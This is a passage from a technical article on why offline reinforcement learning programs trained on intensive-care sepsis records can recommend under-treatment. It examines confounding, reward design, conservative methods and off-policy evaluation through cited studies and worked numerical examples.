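$$(p_{\text{mild}} - p_{\text{intensive}})\,(R_{\text{survival}} - R_{\text{death}})$$

Adding the same number to both rewards does not change this gap, so mild treatment scores higher whenever the terminal reward for survival is greater than the one for death.

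The program would recommend mild treatment for all 200 patients and predict about 38 deaths, but 82 would die. By comparison, 63 would die under the clinicians' mixture of treatments and 58 if everyone received intensive treatment.

More data would not correct the error. With 200 patients, a standard significance test shows that if the two treatments were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand. With 20,000 patients in the same proportions, the program would reach the same wrong conclusion with greater statistical confidence. A rule against rare treatments wouldn't help either, because 85 of the 200 patients received mild treatment.

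If the state recorded which group each patient belonged to, the program could easily correct this by comparing treatments within each group. It could also average each treatment's death rates across the two groups, weighted by group size, which gives 41% for mild treatment and 29% for intensive.

### How severity goes missing

Gottesman and colleagues define a confounder as any information that influenced a treatment decision and also affected its outcome. They point out that no statistical test can establish that the records contain every confounder, so someone with clinical knowledge has to judge whether they do. A clinician's impression that a patient is about to deteriorate may never reach the database. Recorded severity can also be lost when researchers compress a patient's history into a state.

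Treatment can hide severity too. A patient whose mean blood pressure is 70 mmHg on a high dose of norepinephrine is much sicker than one with the same pressure and no drug. If the state leaves out recent treatment, the two may look alike.

Four-hour averages can hide a brief collapse in blood pressure, so a patient rescued by a vasopressor may appear to have had normal pressure all along. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, worried that a program would learn from such records to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. The opposite error seems just as possible. The rescued patients are sicker than others with the same average pressure, so if more of them die, the vasopressor will look harmful.

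Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the AI Clinician, using hourly steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They show one patient whose mean pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period while the program recommended no treatment. They think the program had linked treatment with death because it did not account for cause and effect. This is plausible because every patient in these data received both treatments at some point, so many of the untreated hours probably came from times when patients were doing better. But one patient is not enough to tell how often the program did this, and the rebuilt version used different patients and time steps from the original.

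Gottesman and colleagues tested how much the definition of a state affects the learned treatment policy. They sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that starts from random groupings and improves them, and learned a policy from the result. When they repeated the process four times with different random starts, the new policies matched the original on only 26% (±5) of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14% (±2).

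Two policies choosing uniformly at random among 25 treatments would agree 4% of the time, so these figures are low but above chance. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because treatments with nearly equal values can easily swap ranks. Scarce data probably isn't the whole explanation. The cohort had roughly 250,000 steps, an average of about 100 for each combination of cluster and treatment, although they were surely spread unevenly. The test doesn't measure confounding by severity, but it does show that a recommendation can depend heavily on which patients happen to share a state.

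The clearest example of the problem is a program that Cheng and colleagues (2019) trained to decide when to order blood tests for patients with sepsis or acute kidney failure. These decisions hardly affect survival. The reward had four parts, one of which penalised rises in the SOFA score. Riachi and colleagues object that ordering a test does not directly change the SOFA score. Clinicians test very sick patients more often, and those patients' scores may stay high, so the penalty makes frequent testing look harmful. Neither the state nor the program's choices included the treatments that could have lowered the scores.

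This is an argument about the reward, not a measured result. Cheng and colleagues adjusted their program so that it ordered about as many tests as clinicians had, and added a rule suggesting any test that nobody had ordered for 24 hours. Those precautions would prevent a general collapse in testing, but they might not stop the program from moving tests from the sickest patients to healthier ones.

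### Grouping patients by what matters

In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) traced a bias against treatment to mixed states like the one in the example. They used 21,189 stays from MIMIC-III, with 335,703 four-hour steps. Their program had 200 states and 30 treatments, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of six vasopressor levels. It earned +1 if the patient left hospital alive and −1 if the patient died.

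One explanation for the under-treatment of the sickest patients is that they share a state with healthier patients, who do well with little treatment. The program can't separate the two groups, so it chooses the lower level of treatment for everyone in that state. Ordinary clustering makes such mixtures likely because it gives each standardised measurement the same weight. Two patients who match on dozens of routine measurements can end up in the same cluster despite very different lactate levels.

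Liu and colleagues' remedy was canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method for finding what two sets of variables have in common. It works as follows:

1. For every step, make two lists. List $x$ holds the patient's measurements and the fluids and vasopressors given in the past 12 hours. List $y$ holds the treatment clinicians chose next, whether the patient eventually died, and whether the patient currently had septic shock, sepsis without shock, or neither.
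2. Find the weights $a$ and $b$ that make the weighted sums of the two lists correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\max_{a,b}\ \operatorname{corr}(a^\top x,\; b^\top y)$$

3. Find further pairs of weights in the same way, each giving sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues kept the five strongest.
4. Use the weights on list $x$ to give every step five scores, and cluster the steps by those scores instead of the original measurements.

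A measurement with little bearing on treatment or outcome gets a small weight and hardly affects the grouping. The researchers need list $y$ only to learn the weights, so the program can assign a new patient to a state without knowing how the stay will end.

After this change, patients with and without septic shock were less likely to share a state. Liu and colleagues also compared vasopressor doses within the 15 states with the most septic shock. With ordinary clustering, clinicians had given patients in shock much higher doses than other patients in the same state, but the doses were much closer with the new clustering. The same comparison is a useful check for any program of this kind, because clinicians who treat two recognisable groups in one state differently are probably responding to something the state leaves out.

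Grouping patients into narrower states reduces confounding but leaves fewer records for comparing treatments within each state. In the invented example, separating the sicker patients leaves only ten records of mild treatment among them. If their true mortality on mild treatment is 70%, there is a 5% chance that four or fewer of the ten die, which would make mild treatment look better than intensive treatment, with its 50% mortality. If a finer grouping left only three such patients, the chance of a misleading result would rise to 22%. And if clinicians treated everyone in the new state alike, the program's estimate for any other treatment would again be a guess, because there would be no records of it. Liu and colleagues note that their program could not recommend vasopressors in any state where clinicians had never used them.

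### What the regrouped program recommended

In septic shock, the resulting policy chose the highest fluid volumes more often than clinicians did, the opposite of what we would expect from the bias. It chose the highest vasopressor doses less often than they did. Across all patients, its recommendations were closer to a rule of no vasopressor and minimal fluid than to the clinicians' choices or random treatment. Liu and colleagues attribute the fluid result across all patients to the policy avoiding large volumes in patients who were not in shock, which may be good practice.

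They compared the states before and after the regrouping, but not the recommended doses. They therefore make a good case that mixed states exist and that the method makes them less mixed, but they don't show how much under-treatment it removed.

Liu and colleagues measured the uncertainty in the program's estimates by retraining it 100 times on resampled patients. They counted a clinician's choice as rejected if the program's estimated value for it was below that of its own recommendation with 99% confidence. By this standard, the program rejected 69.9% of clinicians' choices. But resampling measures only the effect of chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect bias in the data, and in the invented example it would confidently reject intensive treatment. The program's estimates also did not distinguish clinicians' treatment from the rule of no vasopressor and minimal fluid,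 which suggests that some confounding remained.

### Adding predicted risk to the reward

Liu and colleagues then added an intermediate reward, like the one Peng and colleagues had used, whenever a patient's predicted risk of death fell at any step before the last. The share of clinicians' choices that the program rejected dropped to 64.0%. The average amount of fluid it recommended fell from 485 to 419 mL per four hours. It also recommended vasopressors less often in both sepsis and septic shock, although high doses became slightly more common in sepsis without shock.

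The program's recommendations moved closer to clinicians' decisions overall, while it recommended less treatment for many of the sicker patients. Both were possible because most of the steps came from patients who were not in shock. The largest change was a cut in fluid for patients without sepsis, and clinicians preferred to give these patients little or none.

The added reward is $z_t - z_{t+1}$, where $z$ is the predicted risk. It resembles the potential-based rewards that leave the best policy unchanged, but it does not meet the theorem's condition that the potential depend only on the state the program uses. The predicted risk came from the patient's detailed measurements, while the program received only the patient's state, which was one of 200.

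Suppose a treatment brings patients into a certain state with an average predicted risk of 0.30, while the average for everyone who leaves that state is 0.20. The treatment loses 0.30 when its patients arrive, but the value of the state adds back only 0.20, so the remaining 0.10 counts against the treatment. If the state recorded each patient's own risk, the two amounts would cancel.

The last step causes a separate problem because its only reward was the +1 or −1. As with the SOFA term in Raghu and colleagues' reward, nothing offsets the final score. Ignoring any discount, a patient who goes home with a predicted risk of 5% therefore earns 0.25 more than an otherwise similar patient who goes home with a risk of 30%. Since survival and death are 2 points apart, that adds as much to the expected reward as a 12.5-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival.

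The model's inputs may explain why vasopressor use fell. Liu and colleagues write in their methods that the model used the same features as the state, which included the doses of the past 12 hours. If so, starting a vasopressor could have lowered the reward even when the drug was helping. Retraining the model without the doses would show whether this happened.

Predicted risk is more useful as a way to correct for initial severity, as in the study of stroke patients. In the invented example, 11% of the less sick patients and 52% of the sicker ones die under the clinicians' mixture of treatments. Given which patients received each treatment, mortality was higher than expected with mild treatment (18.8% against 15.8%) and lower than expected with intensive treatment (40.9% against 43.1%). A reward based on the difference between actual and expected deaths would therefore favour intensive treatment,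 even in the mixed state.

But the correction understates the benefit, showing a gap of 5.2 percentage points between the treatments when the true average benefit is 12. The expected figures already include the effects of treatment, so subtracting them removes part of what the program is meant to learn. The correction also works only if the risk model receives the detail missing from the state. If nobody recorded the difference between the two groups, the model would give both the same risk, and mild treatment would still look better.

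In the stroke study, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the policy learned with the more convincing uncorrected reward beat clinicians by 0.0101, on a scale where one step of the seven-level disability score equals 0.167. Subtracting expected outcomes from the reward cut the advantage to 0.0025, which chance could explain. When disability was measured after a year, the correction cut the advantage from 0.0133 to −0.0004. By the paper's estimate, the correction may have removed up to 27% of any real treatment effect, too little to account for the drop.

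Before the correction, the stroke result had also passed a common sensitivity check, the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a finding away. The E-value showed that it would have to be very strong. This was falsely reassuring because the severity that distorted the result was in the records, and it did so through the reward.

### Comfort care pushes the other way

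Mild treatment looks deadly if the records include enough patients on comfort care, whose clinicians have stopped life-sustaining treatment. Suppose the state in the invented example also contained 32 sicker patients who had moved to comfort care and died. Mortality on mild treatment would then be 48 out of 117, or 41.0%, just above the 40.9% for intensive treatment, and the program would switch to recommending intensive treatment for everyone. That recommendation happens to be right in this example, but the program would have made it even if intensive treatment were useless.

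The same algorithm and reward may therefore under-treat when trained on one hospital's records and over-treat when trained on another's, depending on local practice in withdrawing treatment. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) cites a systematic review in which the share of intensive care deaths that followed withdrawal of treatment ranged from 0% to 84%.

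*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) excluded admissions in which clinicians had withdrawn treatment, as the AI Clinician's designers had done. This removes misleading deaths after mild treatment, but it also removes the earlier part of each stay, when the same patients were often on intensive treatment that failed to save them. The exclusion can therefore make both mild and intensive treatment look better than they are, and its net effect is hard to predict. Liu and colleagues describe no such exclusion, so comfort care may have offset some of the bias they were trying to correct.

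Comfort care affects a program that copies clinicians differently from one that learns from outcomes. Ren and Liao trained a transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences, to reproduce the doses in MIMIC-III from patients' measurements, earlier treatments and returns. They then changed only the lactate values in the test records. As lactate rose to moderate and high levels, the program's doses fell to about 15% below their starting level, then partly recovered at extreme values. Clinical guidelines would call for more treatment. Ren and Liao conclude that the program had learned from patients whose treatment clinicians were withdrawing.

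If Ren and Liao are right, comfort care can cause under-treatment, because a program that imitates clinicians copies the withdrawal of treatment, while one that maximises survival learns to avoid it. But they had no record of which patients had moved to comfort care, so they inferred the cause from the pattern. The altered records were also somewhat artificial, since a patient whose lactate is very high for a whole day would rarely have a healthier patient's other measurements and earlier doses.

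A second program, which did not take earlier treatments as input and learned partly from rewards, raised its doses by about 10% as lactate rose. Ren and Liao credit several features of its design, including weights that reduce the influence of common treatment choices. Because those weights depend on how likely clinicians were to choose each dose given the patient's measurements, they can't single out comfort care if the measurements don't distinguish it from ordinary treatment. The two programs differed in too many ways to tell which change mattered, and the lactate results come from a single training run of each.

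### Severity that nobody recorded

Regrouping patients or subtracting their expected outcomes can account for severity only to the extent that the data reflect it. Recent theoretical work tries to go further by using proxies, recorded quantities that depend on the hidden severity. For example, nurses may check on a patient more often when they are worried, so the number of checks provides some information about severity that the vital signs do not. The treatment history in Liu and colleagues' states may have worked similarly, since past doses reflect what clinicians saw at the time.

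*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) tested a proxy method on simulated intensive care patients over nine hours. The simulated doctors treated high-risk patients more aggressively, but the data did not include the risk. From the third hour on, the corrected model predicted the course of the illness more accurately than the uncorrected one. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar advantage in simpler simulated problems, such as setting prices when demand is hidden, and the advantage grew as the confounding became stronger.

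In a simulation, researchers know the hidden quantity and can choose proxies that track it. With hospital records, they have to assume that the proxies carry enough information about severity, and they can't use the records to confirm this. A proxy may also fail for the sickest patients. If clinicians check everyone in severe shock continuously, the number of checks no longer shows which of them are closest to death.

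## Keeping the policy to treatments clinicians have used

Even with a good reward and a good description of severity, some treatments will have no records, and a program can easily overestimate their value. Designers therefore often restrict the program by forbidding treatments with too few records, keeping the policy close to clinicians' choices, or lowering the estimated value of treatments missing from the records.

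### Minimum counts

The simplest rule lets the program recommend a treatment only if the records contain a minimum number of examples of it in the patient's state. The AI Clinician's minimum was five. Such a rule blocks untried treatments whatever the reward, so it would stop a program from withholding vasopressors from patient D, whom clinicians always treated.

Requiring at least five patients per treatment does little to prevent a treatment from looking better by chance. Suppose again that 40% of patients survive whichever of the 25 treatments they receive, and that the 24 less common treatments have equal numbers of patients. The table gives the chance that at least one of those 24 has an observed survival rate of 60% or more.

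| Patients on each less common treatment | Chance of a misleading result |
|---|---|
| 5 | over 99% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 50 | 8% |

Requiring at least 50 records for each combination of state and treatment would remove most of these flukes. But the AI Clinician had an average of about ten records per combination, so this minimum would have left only the most common treatment choices. Broader states would contain more records but would again group together patients of different severity.

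### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Batch-constrained Q-learning replaces the count with a probability. It first estimates how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment for a patient in that state, then discards treatments that were much less likely than the most common one. Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, describe the version for a fixed list of treatments, which allows treatment $a$ only if

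$$\frac{\pi_b(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \pi_b(a' \mid s)} > t$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the clinicians' policy and $t$ is a threshold that the designer picks. If clinicians chose the most common treatment 40% of the time and $t$ is 0.3, the program may recommend anything they chose more than 12% of the time. The rule allows more treatments where clinicians disagree. If 97% of them made the same choice, the program may recommend only that treatment, but if they split evenly among ten treatments, it may recommend any of the ten.

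The weak point is the estimate of what clinicians would do. It usually comes from a model trained on all patients, most of whom needed no vasopressor. If the model applies that pattern to patients in severe shock, it may give "no vasopressor" a high enough probability that the rule allows it.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning forbids nothing. It changes what the program minimises during training, so that treatments missing from the records end up with low values. For each recorded step, a common form of the objective is

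$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big)^2 + \alpha\Big[\log \sum_{\bar a} e^{Q(s,\bar a)} - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The squared term is the ordinary Q-learning loss for the recorded treatment $a$. The logarithm covers every possible treatment $\bar a$ and roughly equals the largest of their values, so minimising it lowers all of them, especially the highest. Subtracting $Q(s,a)$ pushes the recorded treatment's value back up. The weight $\alpha$ (not the earlier learning rate) sets the strength of this penalty.

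In a hypothetical state, all 100 patients received intensive treatment and 60 died. With a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, intensive treatment has an average return of −0.2, while the estimated value of an untried mild treatment starts at 0. The program in this example stores its value estimates in a table, $\alpha$ is 1, and each update uses all 100 records with a learning rate of 0.1.

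| | Intensive | Mild (untried) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | −0.200 | 0.000 |
| After one update | −0.145 | −0.055 |
| After two updates | −0.098 | −0.107 |

After two updates, intensive treatment has a higher value than the untried mild treatment. With further training, the value of intensive treatment settles back at −0.2 while that of mild treatment keeps falling. If survival scored 0 and death −1, intensive treatment would still move ahead, but after six updates instead of two, so the zero point of the reward no longer decides which treatment ranks higher. The penalty has this effect because it acts on the values of all treatments in every recorded state, including those nobody gave. It replaces an accidental assumption that mild treatment works with a deliberate assumption that it doesn't, without adding any information about the treatment.

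### When the milder doses are the common ones

The penalty also affects treatments that clinicians gave only occasionally. For a single decision and a table of values, setting the slope of the objective to zero gives the value at which each recorded treatment settles:

$$Q(a) = \bar R(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\sigma(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

$\bar R(a)$ is the treatment's average return, and $\beta(a)$ is its share of the records. $\sigma(a)$ is $e^{Q(a)}$ divided by the sum of $e^{Q}$ over all treatments. Rarer treatments have a smaller $\beta(a)$, so the program marks them down more.

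Suppose clinicians gave 90 of 100 equally sick patients mild treatment, and 27 died. They gave the other ten intensive treatment, and two died. The average returns are +0.4 for mild and +0.6 for intensive treatment. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the values settle at about +0.44 and +0.25, and the program recommends mild treatment. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, they settle at about +0.40 and +0.56, and it recommends intensive treatment.

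It is reasonable to distrust an estimate based on ten patients, but the formula uses the share of patients treated intensively, not the number. It would apply the same markdown to 1,000 intensively treated patients out of 10,000, even though they would easily pass a minimum-count rule. Multiplying both rewards by the same factor, which is harmless in ordinary Q-learning, can also change what a conservative program recommends. If survival scored +100 and death −100, with $\alpha$ still at 0.1, the values would be about 40 and 59, with intensive treatment having the higher value.

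This is a second way the policy can under-treat patients. In the sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues described, a policy could favour mild treatment for the sickest patients because clinicians almost never gave it to them, so its estimated value was a guess. Here, the policy favours mild treatment because clinicians usually gave it. More caution corrects the guess but strengthens the bias towards common treatments. Where clinicians nearly always treat severe shock intensively, the penalty favours intensive treatment, so this second problem mainly threatens patients who need more treatment than most people in their state receive.

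### Resampling the records

Nambiar and colleagues tried to correct this bias. Their sepsis data covered 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, with the usual 25 treatments. The reward was 0 until the last step, then −1 if the patient died within 48 hours and +1 otherwise. The lowest level of both fluid and vasopressor made up 27.1% of recorded choices, and they reported 1.9% for the rarest combination. They warned that existing offline methods might therefore recommend treatment that was not intensive enough.

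Their remedy changes how often each treatment appears in the training data. They calculated the average number of records per treatment and set a target at some multiple of it. They then drew records at random, with repeats, to bring the common treatments down to the target, the rare ones up to it, or both. Doing both gives each of the 25 treatments an equal share of 4%. This multiplied the rarest treatment's records by 23.7, so its share must have started at about 0.2%, not 1.9%.

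Nambiar and colleagues trained each version on three random splits of the patients and estimated its return from the records:

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100% | 0.095 ± 0.038 |
| Conservative, $\alpha$ = 1.0 | 30.1% | 0.175 ± 0.018 |
| Conservative, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 31.3% | 0.203 ± 0.075 |
| Common treatments reduced | 28.0% | 0.191 ± 0.053 |
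| Rare treatments increased | 28.5% | 0.180 ± 0.044 |
| Both | 25.3% | 0.210 ± 0.035 |

As intended, resampling made the program recommend the highest doses of fluid and vasopressor more often. The evidence that patients would benefit is thin. The best resampled policy scored 0.035 higher than the plain conservative one, no more than the variation between its three runs. When the researchers resampled only by reducing the common treatments, the score ranged from 0.122 to 0.248 depending on the limit. The scale is also suspect, because a return of 0.095 for clinicians would mean that about 45% of patients died within 48 hours, roughly twice the share who die within 90 days in similar records. The results don't separate patients by severity, so it is unclear whether the sickest received more treatment.

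Copying records adds no patients. If two people happened to survive on a rare treatment, repeating their records 24 times makes them look like 48 survivors. The method also gives a treatment the same weight in every state. In a state where clinicians already give 90% of patients high doses, multiplying the high-dose records by five and cutting the untreated patients' records to a fifth raises the high-dose share to 99.6%. That protects the sickest patients from under-treatment, but the share would rise just as much if high doses were harming them.

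The same researchers found clearer signs of the second route in diabetes, using 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people in Singapore. When a patient's long-term blood sugar was above target, clinicians stepped up treatment at 40.3% of visits, and the conservative program trained on their decisions did so at 37.8%. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 raised the program's figure to 57.5%, and full resampling raised it to 76.1%. Removing the conservative penalty altogether is hardly a solution, because a double Q-network without it stepped up treatment at 97.5% of these above-target visits and agreed with clinicians at only 1.5% of all visits.

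A more recent sepsis system has a similar imbalance. In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026) measured how often programs with four treatment options matched clinicians' choices. A batch-constrained program matched 75% of decisions to give nothing, 65% of decisions to give both fluids and vasopressors, 25% of those to give vasopressors alone and 3% of those to give fluids alone. These figures don't show what the program chose when it differed from clinicians, so it may have chosen heavier treatment in some of those cases.

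Kumar and colleagues added artificial records of the two rare options and used a method that copies clinicians' choices but gives more weight to those with better results than expected. They combined it with two programs trained only to predict clinicians' choices, either of which could replace its recommendation with fluids or vasopressors. The combination matched 60% of clinicians' decisions to give fluids alone and 60% of their decisions to give vasopressors alone. Agreement with clinicians is weak evidence of whether patients would do better, and artificial records add no real outcomes. The design also leaves decisions about newly admitted patients in the highest risk group to clinicians, which avoids the problem for the patients most exposed to it.

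Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment*, applied the restriction at the other end of the severity scale. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, their program calculated values from the treatment clinicians gave next instead of from the highest-valued one. For patients with higher scores, it used the highest-valued treatment, because the researchers thought there was too little agreed expertise on severe cases to guide it. The restriction therefore leaves out the patients for whom untried treatments are most dangerous. Even so, the program recommended more vasopressor overall than clinicians gave, which is another exception to the usual finding, although Wu and colleagues don't report doses for the sickest patients separately. They estimate that the program would raise survival from 83.3% to 97.8%, which would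 prevent about seven in eight deaths.

### Removing options before optimising survival

Shirali and colleagues restrict the program's choices by what treatments seem to do to patients, instead of by how common they are. Their method uses organ failure and lactate to rule treatments out, then leaves the final choice to survival:

1. Train a network to estimate five values for each treatment: one for 90-day survival (+100 or −100), and one each for the changes in SOFA score and lactate over one step and over two.
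2. Pick random weights for the five values, add them up, and draw a treatment, with higher totals more likely to come up.
3. Repeat this many times, and discard any treatment that never comes up.
4. Train a second network on survival alone, choosing only among the treatments that are left.

The two-stage method keeps a treatment if it looks good under some plausible weighting of SOFA scores against survival, so nobody has to choose an exact weighting. In a sepsis simulator, where the researchers could observe the real results, raising the weight on intermediate rewards from 0.1 to 1 lowered the return of ordinary Q-learning from 2 to −8. The two-stage method was stable across the weights they tried.

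They then applied it to 20,912 stays from MIMIC-III, adding a light conservative penalty:

| Pruning strength | Treatments left out of 25 | Clinicians' choice still available | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.7 | 94.7% | 32 ± 12 |
| 40 | 11.6 | 83.3% | 41 ± 15 |
| 160 | 4.1 | 49.4% | 66 ± 19 |

Clinicians scored 51.9, the best plain conservative program scored 35, and the best batch-constrained program scored 51. The strictest pruning scored highest, but its lead over clinicians was smaller than its standard error, and about half the time it had removed the treatment the clinicians chose.

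The method mostly discarded extreme doses and combinations that Shirali and colleagues considered incoherent, such as little fluid with a high dose of vasopressor. That combination may be right for a patient in severe shock who has already had several litres of fluid. As explained earlier, changes in SOFA score and lactate can also both penalise vasopressors, so pruning could discard a useful drug. Including survival among the five values could prevent that, but the paper doesn't break down the discarded treatments by severity.

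### Can caution make up for a wrong reward?

Cautious methods may depend less on the reward than one would expect. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports training about 16,000 programs on simulated robot tasks. Many of the programs were trained with a reward that was zero everywhere, random, or the reverse of the true one. When trained on records of a hopping robot, programs with these wrong rewards often made the robot hop better and stay upright longer than the programs that had produced the records.

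The recording stopped when the robot fell, so the records contain nothing after a fall. A cautious program avoids situations it has no data on, so it avoids falling. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct" and prove that it leads to good policies under three main conditions. The algorithm must be cautious enough, the records must include what the best policy would do, and staying within the records must itself tend to produce good results.

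The effect also disappeared in some of their experiments. When all the records of a running robot had the same length, training with wrong rewards did no better than copying the data in most cases. Learning from records of a mixture of good and bad programs required a good reward, because a policy could behave in many different ways and still stay within the data. Conservative Q-learning failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a walking robot.

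Li and colleagues ran no tests on hospital data, but they suggest the last condition may hold in healthcare because qualified people make the decisions and avoid the worst ones. That seems right for patient D, since a sufficiently cautious program would recommend a vasopressor even if the reward were reversed.

The condition looks doubtful for sepsis patients in general. The robot's records stop when it falls, but hospital records follow many patients through their decline to death. A program can therefore stay within those records and still repeat a course of treatment that ended in death, and only the reward steers it away. The length of a record doesn't show how well the patient did, since a short stay may mean a quick death or a quick recovery. Under its formula, conservative Q-learning ranks treatments by how often clinicians gave them if the reward is zero everywhere. That works for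 patient D, but in the diabetes clinics it would usually leave treatment unchanged. Li and colleagues warn that where the data are biased against the behaviour the user wants, even the correct reward will not produce it.

They propose measuring this influence by retraining with the zero, random and reversed rewards. Anyone can compare the resulting policies' recommendations, although scoring the policies properly would require trying them out. If a sepsis program recommends the same doses for the sickest patients under the original and reversed rewards, those doses come from the records and the algorithm's tendency to stay close to them, and changing the reward is unlikely to improve them.

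### Treatments nobody gave

All these restrictions have a drawback, which the four invented patients from earlier illustrate. The table shows what would happen to the program's original recommendation for each patient under a minimum of five records, a batch-constrained threshold of 0.3, and a conservative penalty.

| Recommendation | Records out of 100 | Harmful? | Minimum count | Batch-constrained | Conservative |
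|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop the vasopressor | 40 | No | Allowed | Allowed | Slightly lowered |
| B: double the usual vasopressor dose | 3 | No | Forbidden | Forbidden | Strongly lowered |
| C: give another litre of fluid | 70 | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Slightly raised |
| D: give no vasopressor | 0 | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden | Lowered without limit |

The rules protect patient D, but they also prevent patient B from getting a stronger dose that is safe and might be better. They don't help patient C, because most clinicians made the same mistake. None of the rules can distinguish B from D, because they measure only how often clinicians gave a treatment.

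Results from Shirali and colleagues suggest that a strict rule can give up potential improvement over current care. As they raised the batch-constrained threshold from 0.05 to 0.3, the policy's agreement with clinicians rose from 36.5% to 42.8%, and its estimated return rose from 31 to 51, close to the clinicians' 51.9. On those estimates, the strictest version was safe mainly in the sense that it did about as well as current care.

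A designer can loosen the rules, but no setting lets the program find a treatment absent from its data and confirm that it works. If every patient in a hospital's records had received liberal fluids, a cautious program trained on those records would never suggest restricting fluids. Researchers learned that fluid restriction was about as safe by assigning patients to it in trials such as CLASSIC.

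## Why the usual evaluations can approve under-treatment

To decide whether a learned policy is worth testing in a trial, researchers use off-policy evaluation to estimate from existing records how well it would perform, as the AI Clinician's designers did. The estimate is most reliable where the policy agrees with clinicians. If a policy withholds treatment that clinicians would give to the sickest patients, the estimate is less reliable for the patients who have most to lose, and the policy can still score higher than current care.

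### Counting the patients who match

Most of these estimates rest on importance sampling, which gives each recorded patient a weight so that the group as a whole resembles patients treated under the new policy. Gottesman and colleagues give the basic formula in their 2018 paper:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

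$N$ is the number of patients, $R_n$ is the return of patient $n$, and $w_n$ is that patient's weight. The weight is a product with one factor for each step of the stay. Each factor is the probability that the new policy, $\pi_e$, would choose the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that clinicians, $\pi_b$, would choose it.

The 70-year-old woman with pneumonia received treatments (4, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 1), survived, and had a return of 98.01. Suppose clinicians choose those treatments in those states with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Most learned policies are fixed, meaning they recommend a single treatment in each state, so their $\pi_e$ is always 1 or 0.

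| New policy's recommendations | Factors | Her weight |
|---|---|---|
| The same three treatments | 2, 2.5, 2 | 10 |
| The same, but no vasopressor at step 2 | 2, 0, 2 | 0 |

The weight of 10 compensates for clinicians giving this exact sequence only one time in ten. A single disagreement makes the weight 0, which removes her whole record from the estimate, including her survival.

Clinicians' treatment rarely matches the policy at every step of a long stay. If clinicians agree with the policy half the time at each step, their treatment will match it throughout for one in eight patients with three steps, but for only one in 8,192 patients with thirteen.

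With so few matches, the basic formula is very unstable. Gottesman and colleagues obtained values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Researchers therefore usually divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. This version, called weighted importance sampling, averages returns that patients actually had, so its estimates stay within the range, but they are somewhat biased.

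### What happens to patients in severe shock

An invented example with one decision per patient shows how both versions handle untreated shock. Of 1,000 patients, 900 are moderately ill. Clinicians treat half of them, and 10% of each half die. The other 100 are in severe shock. Clinicians treat them all, and 60 die, but 90 would have died without treatment.

The policy under evaluation never treats anyone, so only the 450 untreated patients match it, and each has a weight of 2. Every patient in severe shock was treated and therefore has a weight of 0.

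| Reward for survival / death | Clinicians | Never treat, basic estimate | Never treat, weighted estimate | Never treat, true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 / −100 | 70 | 72 | 80 | 64 |
| +100 / 0 | 85 | 81 | 90 | 82 |
| 0 / −100 | −15 | −9 | −10 | −18 |

The weighted estimate ranks never treating above current care under all three rewards, even though never treating is worse under each of them. The estimate averages over untreated patients, none of whom was in shock.

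The basic estimate depends on the reward's zero point. Patients in shock add nothing to the sum but still count in $N$, so the formula in effect gives each of them a return of 0, which is also the starting value of an untried treatment in a table. The estimate correctly ranks the policy below the clinicians only under the reward that scores death as 0. A reward that only penalises death can make an untried treatment look good during both training and evaluation.

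Gottesman and colleagues found the same thing in real records. They compared their learned policy with the clinicians' policy, random treatment, and a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. Under one weighted estimator, never giving either treatment looked best. The only patients whose care matched that policy had received neither treatment, and they were at lower risk to begin with.

### A few patients with short stays

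The effective sample size of such an estimate is the number of patients who meaningfully affect it. Gottesman and colleagues split their data at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and testing it on the rest. On average, 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps, or 52 hours, in the data as a whole.

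The researchers also tested a policy that always chose the treatment clinicians gave most often in each state. Even though this is as close to the clinicians as a fixed policy can get, only 167 patients matched it throughout, with stays averaging six steps. In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues point out that the matching patients are unrepresentative as well as few. They suggest that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice.

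Counting the patients with non-zero weights can still flatter an estimate, because one of them may outweigh all the others. A stricter definition of effective sample size allows for this:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

Four patients with weights of 97, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of about 1.06.

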